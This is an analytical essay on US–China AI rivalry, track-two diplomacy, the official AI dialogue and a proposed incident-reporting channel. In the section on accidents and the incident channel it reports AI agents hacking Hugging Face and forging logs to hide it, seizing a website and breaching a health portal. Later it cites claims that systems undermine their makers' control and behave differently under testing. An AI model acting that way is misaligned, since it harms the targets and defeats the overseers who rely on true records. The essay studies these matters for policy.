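Horinger could manage a training run of that size. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, 81,000 of them would need about 36 days to do 10²⁶ operations. The site has other work to do, though, and a Chinese lab would need algorithms as efficient as Anthropic's. Labs also use a lot of computing power for experiments and for serving customers, so having 14 times as much is still a big advantage. But an American official would be wrong to conclude from photographs of Horinger that China could not train a leading model.

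The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, if outsiders misjudged a company that publishes as much as Anthropic, American guesses about Chinese labs are unlikely to be much better, and Chinese guesses about American labs may well have been wrong in the same direction.

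### Models that outsiders have not seen

Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased Anthropic models. The newest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, which the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported the next morning in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The published gaps leave out models that companies have built but not yet released. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A Chinese model that matched Mythos in September would have looked three months behind but would really have been seven months behind. Chinese labs may also be holding models back, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

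Companies can correct such errors by publishing more. OpenAI has released a record of how well its models predict text, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing it shows competitors where the company stands. However, a foreign analyst who had only these figures could misjudge which models are more capable. Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 did, but scored 137 on an index of general ability, against 149 for o3.

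### Whether China is racing

Many Americans believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would use it to dominate the world. In *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe it while others may be exaggerating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The US Air Force had a similar interest in the belief that the Soviet Union had a large missile force.

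The story is frightening because its believers expect superintelligence to let one country disarm all its rivals with little loss to itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning. They expect that once AI can do most AI research, the leading country's progress will speed up and its lead will start to grow by itself. That country will then use its lead to develop the new weapons and defences it needs to disarm the others.

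A government that accepts this believes that coming second would mean ruin, so it will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. If it also prefers winning to mutual restraint, Jervis's stag hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance will not help. A mistake about what the technology can do could therefore start a race even between governments that understood each other's intentions perfectly. In 2024 an official American commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches humans at most tasks.

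China wants to lead in AI. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed it among the states announcing ambitious goals for global leadership. The head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba has called human-level AI the company's main objective. Beijing objects to safety measures that might stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

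But a government can want the world's best AI industry without planning to use superintelligence to control other countries. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy so far than in the nuclear arms race, and think that China is not obviously behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. China's best-known labs give their models away, which would be odd in a race expected to give the winner a permanent advantage. The American government has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, so it has not always acted as if it were in such a race either.

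This evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of what China has done in public, but it is weaker evidence of what China's leaders want. China would build modest data centres whether it was short of chips or had chosen not to race. A company that is behind and wants customers also has reason to give its models away, and it could stop at any time. The Soviet germ weapons programme showed how much a closed government can hide inside civilian institutes, though a very large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter for growing germs.

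In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". That could be true even if China is not racing. His company would benefit from policies that held back Chinese competitors, but he also called in the essay for developers to slow down for safety, so he was not simply using China as a reason to speed up.

To readers in Beijing, a proposal to slow down may still have looked like a plan to freeze the race while the Americans were ahead, since it came from someone who also said that China must not lead. Shortly before the essay appeared, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media had criticised Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries.

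Rendall and colleagues warn that if Americans keep saying China is already racing, China may feel forced to race. That would be a spiral in Jervis's sense, and it would make the American belief look correct in hindsight.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese leaders often warn publicly about the dangers of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who coordinates China's AI policy, criticised "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence could kill everyone.

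Some Chinese scientists go further than their leaders in warning about AI. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute.

Chinese foreign policy experts tend to talk about the rivalry itself. The newsletter AI Safety in China collected several of their views from May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, which is the security dilemma. She wanted the two sides to exchange information about safety incidents and testing methods, but said that China would not let the United States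 alone decide how to assess the risks. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, thought that talk of a race deepened mistrust and gave developers the wrong incentives. She considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow technical exchanges.

These statements are weaker evidence than they may seem. MIRI chose its examples to show that China wants to coordinate, and the experts in the newsletter do not speak for their government. A country that is behind also has a good reason to call for restraint whether or not it fears the technology, because restraint by the leader helps it catch up. Actions that required China to give something up would be more convincing, but its record is mixed. In late summer 2026 China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement to discourage new AI-specific rules.

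Even so, the scientists' statements should be taken seriously. Yao and Yi Zeng give technical reasons for their concern, which an American researcher can assess without guessing their motives. Yi Zeng has also signed an international call to pause the largest AI experiments, which would have applied to Chinese labs too.

China sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem, George Chen of the American consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reuters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. The Chinese had some reason for concern, because the security reviews of new models that Trump set up in June were voluntary, and by early September his government had not published the criteria.

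### The quarrel over copying

The two governments also interpret the business practice of distillation very differently. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can save much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create its Kimi K3 model. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them Moonshot, Alibaba and the start-up DeepSeek, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", and several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

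An American company can see which accounts sent it suspicious numbers of questions and may be able to trace them to a Chinese firm, but it cannot see what the firm did with the answers. Establishing what officials in Beijing knew is much harder. They might have organised the copying, tolerated it or learned of it from news reports. Beijing's denial does not show which, because the government would probably have denied the charge in any of these cases.

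It is also unclear how much the copying achieved. If Chinese labs depend on it, they should fall further behind when American companies make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months. But the US government was restricting Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, so either measure could explain a wider gap. American officials could be overstating what China gained, as the Cox report probably did with the stolen warhead secrets.

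The charge also fits badly with the fear of a Chinese lead. Distillation can bring a lab close to the best model, but passing it takes a good deal of original research, because there is nothing better to copy. An American who thinks that Chinese labs survive mainly by copying should therefore worry less about their getting ahead.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Xiao warned in May 2026 that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Two incidents that year made this mistake easier to imagine. Both involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using computer tools. In the spring, a group of agents built on OpenAI's models took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In July, nearly 700 of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, and tried to hide the hack by forging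 logs.

Neither target was Chinese, so the incidents do not show how Beijing would react. If similar agents had broken into the network of a Chinese hospital or power company, investigators would have traced the intrusion to computers rented by an American firm. They would also have found skilled hacking, coordination between hundreds of attackers and an attempt to destroy the evidence, all of which they would normally associate with a foreign intelligence service.

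The forged logs would be especially misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese investigators start out thinking an attack and an accident are equally likely. If attackers forge logs 80 per cent of the time and faulty software does so 5 per cent of the time, finding forged logs raises the probability of an attack to 94 per cent. But if runaway AI agents forge logs as often as human attackers do, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Investigators who relied on experience from before AI agents could therefore become almost certain of an attack that never happened.

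An American denial might not persuade anyone. The White House could truthfully say that it knew nothing about the intrusion, but it would say the same if it had ordered one. The company might not know either, since swarms of agents can operate for months before anyone notices. Chinese officials might doubt that a leading American AI company had acted without its government's knowledge. American agencies have already made a similar assumption about distillation by Chinese firms, so they might be just as slow to believe a denial from Beijing if a Chinese agent broke into an American network.

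Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that named points of contact and agreed ways of classifying incidents could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. That September, Washington proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of such incidents. It would work best if the country responsible could send evidence with its explanation, such as the agents' instructions and the company's records of what the agents did. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, and that excuse will become more believable as real accidents become more common.

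## The Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the official US–China AI dialogue

American and Chinese experts had already spent years role-playing AI accidents together in private when the US government proposed its notification system. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began track two talks on AI and national security in October 2019. By February 2026 they had held 14 rounds, under three American administrations.

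The participants' fullest account is the transcript of a public event, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). After a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, someone from Brookings suggested a dialogue to the chair of the Tsinghua centre, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said that people in both capitals were already speaking of an AI arms race while their governments barely talked to each other about AI. He feared the kind of spiral Jervis described.

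Colin Kahl, who led the American team in 2025, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden. His team included specialists in war games, AI safety and China policy. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said that nearly 30 experts contributed to the Chinese team's work. According to CISS (2026), more than 40 people from the two teams attended the 14th round, in Munich. The talks usually take place in neutral countries, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for them.

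The group published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks the privacy and the dinners built enough trust to keep the group going through the pandemic, when it had to meet online.

None of these people could speak for their country's armed forces. When a journalist asked at the event how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody answered at first. Then Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said the United States had published its policies on military AI and the group was still waiting for China to do the same. After 11 rounds of talks, the participants apparently had no account of Chinese military policy they could share.

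### Memos and war games

Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful were about the ways AI can fail. If American officials believe that China does not understand these dangers, they will expect it to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and may feel that they have to hurry too. The memos showed that the Chinese experts, at least, understood the dangers. Meserole said this helped his side answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready.

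This is the most specific claim that the talks corrected a misperception. But Meserole didn't name any official who changed his mind or any weapon that the Pentagon delayed. A memo from a Beijing university is also weak evidence of what a Chinese general would do if he thought he was losing a war.

Schneider designed the group's war games. They began as short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-guided weapon firing by accident, and later covered the use of AI in nuclear decisions. She wrote them so that the accident could happen to either country, and when the group met in person she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that each tended to pick the dangers that worried it most. Delegates can suggest a game about a weakness in their country's systems without admitting that the weakness exists.

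The talks also brought out a disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people's mental abilities. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that it would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said current methods would not lead to it. Xiao added that scientists in China argued fiercely about this.

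If China's leaders agreed with Lu in January 2025, they were probably not racing to build superintelligence at the time, though many Americans believed they were. But Lu said he spoke only for himself, and AI has improved enormously since then. The group's agenda has changed as AI has improved. In its first years it mostly discussed weapons, but in February 2026 it spent much of its time on how people might lose control of AI systems and how to prevent this.

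### Two glossaries side by side

Early on, the participants found that they were using the same words for different things. Each team wrote its own glossary, so that readers could compare the two, rather than trying to agree on definitions. CISAC and its Chinese counterpart, by contrast, had tried to agree on translations of nuclear terms. The teams discussed their first six terms in February 2024, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They compared the definitions their governments had published.

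Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out in August, and the teams have added to it twice. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025) describes how the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks at a meeting in Munich and then each defined nine of them.

Definitions matter most when a government makes a promise. Suppose one government calls a weapon autonomous only if nobody can stop it once it is running, while another uses the word for any weapon that picks its own targets. Both could promise not to build autonomous weapons, but the first would give up very little. Setting the two definitions side by side exposes this difference, which a single agreed definition might have hidden behind a vague phrase, but the governments would still have to resolve it before the promise meant much.

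### The talks in Thailand

A second group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official AI talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, and an unnamed former senior official.

In one of their exercises, an AI weapon belonging to "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" mistakenly kills the other country's pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. The country responsible would have to show that it had tested the weapon properly and been open about its safety standards beforehand. The Chinese participants had preferred to discuss broad principles, but the former official said this persuaded them to go into detail.

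The group then worked on standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so the standards had to cover how a government could find the cause of an accident itself and convince its rival that it had fixed the problem. The work was useful, but the discussion could turn ugly. A Chinese official once proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, and when the Americans objected, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former official thought the remark might have been a joke.

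The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to see them again afterwards. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was reporting to Chinese intelligence, and did not mind, because what was said would reach Beijing faster that way. Soviet minders at Pugwash had served much the same purpose.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. Their governments met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In Brookings' *From Geneva*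 (2026), Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

That August, a Chinese account of talks between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, suggested there would be a second round of the AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). No second round took place before Biden left office. But when Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

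Little happened officially for the next year and a half. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to the Tsinghua report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to resume official talks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

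The first session took place that September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the regular talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's foreign ministry calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

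The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he later spoke only of a "major military operation". The second version is much weaker, because it would let software decide by itself to shoot down a drone. Even in a major operation, it might be enough for an officer to give the order to begin and let the software choose every target.

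As VOA reported, no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The Chinese version was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Neither government has explained how it would carry out the agreement or check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the agreement is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments acknowledge in similar words.

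The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No results from the session seem to have become public by early December.

### Whether the unofficial talks mattered

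The nuclear statement by Biden and Xi is the official outcome that the talks are most likely to have influenced. In April 2024, seven months before the statement, Brookings reported that its group had agreed that humans "must maintain control over" the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders used much the same words. Kahl said in January 2025 that his group was proud to see them endorse the principle.

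But the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, written while Kahl ran its policy office, had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions. So the idea may have come to the unofficial talks from the American government. The published evidence does not show why China agreed. MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. This seems likely, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

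Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, credited the glossary, but the dates make this doubtful. The glossary came out less than three months before the leaders met, and the group had agreed on the nuclear principle well before that.

Suppose the talks raised the chance of such a statement from 40 to 60 per cent, which would be a big effect for a few dozen experts. There would still be a two-in-three chance that the leaders would have made the statement they made without the talks.

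An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks claimed more broadly that without track two talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. He argued that officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. This explanation is plausible, but he was describing his own success. The United States and China had also both signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain earlier that month, so officials in both countries were already dealing with the subject.

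The Geneva meeting counts against the unofficial talks. In early April 2024, weeks before the meeting, Brookings published suggestions for the official agenda, including military AI and cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. Its group had been meeting for more than four years and included well-connected former officials. Yet the two governments sent different kinds of people to discuss different things. Unofficial contacts were ideally suited to warn each side about what the other expected, but either nobody did so or nobody in government listened.

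An announcement by Anthropic explains the 2026 restart of the official dialogue better than track two does. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the restart to 7 April, when the company said that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to fix their own systems, but none of them was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. This gave both governments a reason to talk, and they agreed to do so about five weeks after the announcement.

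The experts may have had more influence over what the governments then discussed. At Munich in February 2026, the Brookings–Tsinghua group talked about loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and biological security. In September, Bessent listed runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible subjects for the official dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In an essay of 11 May, Xiao also called for stronger communication channels about major AI incidents, four months before the two governments agreed to create such a channel.

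The subjects match closely, but they were the obvious ones in 2026. Xiao herself took her examples from an international report by more than 100 AI experts. The hacking of Hugging Face in July was a stronger reason to set up a channel than any essay. The officials who negotiated the channel were mainly trade negotiators with no known connection to the Brookings group.

Several other groups were also holding talks, which makes it harder to credit any one of them. AI scientists had their own separate dialogues. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) published an agreement by American and Chinese experts who had discussed AI and more contact between the governments. A track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 also had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

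R. David Edelman, a member of the American team and a former official, makes a more modest case. He says officials don't have time for 100-hour discussions, and an outside group can explore ideas that governments are free to deny or ignore. The Brookings group kept meeting while the governments held no AI talks, so when official interest returned, both countries had people who knew the subject and each other. Xiao admitted that tension between the two countries had limited what the group achieved, and said new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

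### What the incident channel needs

The White House announced the channel without saying which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA asked several specialists what the channel would need in order to work (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

The governments first need to decide which AI incidents to report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a message to Beijing, but Chan's might not have, because the direct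 effects were apparently small.

A low threshold could bury the important messages under trivial ones. But if the governments wait for serious harm, the first message will arrive when the other side is already looking for someone to blame. A sensible compromise might be to give early notice of any break-in at a hospital, a power company or a military network, however little damage it does. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that if an incident touched the systems that control nuclear weapons, both leaders should be told quickly.

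Governments also cannot pass on what companies have not told them. Triolo said both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Voluntary reporting can be slow. In the Australian case, the break-in happened in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to the magazine Information Age. That delay would be far too long for a channel meant to prevent a crisis.

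Triolo expected the channel to need its own technical staff to interpret the report, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutes, because an ordinary duty officer could not tell an accident from an attack. Staff on both sides would also need to agree on the meaning of terms such as "loss of control", and the unofficial glossaries could help directly with this. The two militaries hold separate talks on crisis communication, and met for them in Washington in early November. The governments will therefore have to decide who sends the message when an AI agent gets into a military network.

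Finally, each side will worry about what its messages reveal. A useful notice might disclose a weakness in a company's security or the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thought the channel would last only if the two sides protected such information. Chan, in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), suggested starting with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. Neither government would learn much about those incidents, but the staff could practise using the channel before they had to send an important message.

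### How much more is possible

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to concede much. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks, and earlier in the year he had hoped for agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI and modest limits on American AI.

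The events of November mostly support him. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent did expect the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would go beyond a hotline. But exchanging methods would not require either country to build anything more slowly.

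James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control as a model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, prefers technical exchanges in which each country improves its own safety practices without waiting for concessions from the other. One topic he suggests is how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Engineers in both countries need to solve that problem anyway, and Americans can check a Chinese solution by trying it.

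Some former officials support continuing the dialogue even if it never produces an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that Washington uses dialogue to see where Chinese AI is going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

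She is right that the talks can inform Washington, and American nuclear scientists did learn a lot from their visits to China. But if Chinese officials read her remarks and conclude that the Americans are coming to look for weaknesses, they have a good reason to keep their best engineers at home and send diplomats instead, as they did in Geneva.

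## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most people in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks study security or foreign policy. Some of the scientists who developed modern AI meet their Chinese counterparts in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four professors founded it in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two are Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

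The comparison with Pugwash is deliberate. Participants at the second meeting wrote in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that cooperation between scientists and governments in the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presented IDAIS as a successor to Pugwash, which he credited with influencing five arms agreements, although there is little evidence of its influence on most of them. His article appeared in a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the third meeting. Like Pugwash, IDAIS publishes a statement after each meeting.

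Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk run the series through a non-profit, the Safe AI Forum. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. In the month of the first meeting, Heide co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that drew on research about earlier events and track two diplomacy. IDAIS says that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which rules out one conflict of interest but does not identify the forum's funders.

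### From red lines to hackers

The founders held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The 19 people who signed its statement thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. They did not say where the red lines should be. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

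In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines for AI. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and it should not unduly increase its own power. It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or to consistently mislead its makers and regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

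Some of these red lines would prohibit very little. The first forbids AI systems from improving themselves without human approval and assistance. A company that asks its model to help design the next one has given both, so it would not be crossing that red line.

The Venice meeting, in September 2024, focused more on how to tell whether a model was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) said that developers of the most capable models should first have to make a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists. It also called for research into how states could use audits, software records or devices built into AI chips to check one another's claims, such as declarations of large training runs. This was the closest the series had come to verification, the problem that held up the test ban. The methods still had to be invented,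 since nobody yet had an equivalent of the seismograph for AI.

By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the participants no longer described the danger as mostly in the future. They wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. If so, companies were approaching the Beijing red line on deception 16 months after the scientists had drawn it, without consequences. The participants now asked for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate the checking. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, noted in its *Special Edition* that much of the rest repeated earlier statements.

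Participants at the London meeting in April 2026 saw people misusing AI as the main danger. They expected that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states had possessed. They thought the same would happen with biological weapons, but more slowly. They asked governments to test new models for these abilities and delay the release of dangerous ones, under a legal compact and not just voluntary promises. They also wanted compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Loss of control, the subject of the whole Shanghai meeting, came up once, near the end.

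The Oxford statement had already mentioned terrorists, so this was a change of emphasis. Timing partly explains it. The London meeting opened ten days after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do, and the participants pointed out that AI could now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attacks by criminals and terrorists are also an easier subject for Americans and Chinese to discuss. Neither government wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, and the US Treasury secretary gave much the same aim for the official talks a month later. The participants left out the attacks that the two countries might make on each other.

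The signatories did not soften their demands, though. They said delaying release was especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the rule would heavily burden Chinese companies. Yao and Zhang's signatures are therefore better evidence of real concern than another general warning would have been.

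### Who signed and who did not

The lists of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* are a rough guide to who took part in the first four meetings, but they are not attendance lists. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, but Concordia AI thought his 2025 trip to Shanghai was his first visit to China.

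Some signatories worked for AI companies. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. The Chinese signatories included the founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the head of research at ByteDance and a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, signed in Shanghai. But no one on the four lists of signatories gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba as an affiliation.

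No one listed a post in the armed forces either. The Soviet side brought generals to the 1967 meeting on missile defence, whereas IDAIS proposed rules on cyberattacks and weapons design apparently without hearing from the people who would have to give something up. AI scientists can explain how a model might escape its makers' control, but they probably don't know what either military plans to do with AI.

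The scientists had much better access to officials in China than in the United States. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". After the Shanghai meeting they again presented their statement to senior officials and executives. In Venice they met a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers described no comparable session with American officials in their accounts of the first four.

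### China's AI safety body

IDAIS probably had its clearest effect on the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025. Its leaders call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It names four notable figures behind the association, all of whom had signed IDAIS statements: Yao; Yi Zeng; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

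Participants brought some of the dialogues' wording to CnAISDA. In Venice, the scientists wrote that the world's first steps showed cooperation on AI safety was possible "despite geopolitical tensions", and called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. Five months later, a document handed out at CnAISDA's launch made the same points in almost the same words. It also called for the ability to curb the "operation of dangerous models", a phrase from the Beijing statement. The match is unsurprising, since institutes led by Yao and Xue hosted the launch.

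It is much less clear that the ideas went any further. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models itself. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the government had supported its creation. Singer and colleagues think the government mostly wanted a place in international discussions, and that people worried about catastrophic risks are a minority in Chinese AI policy.

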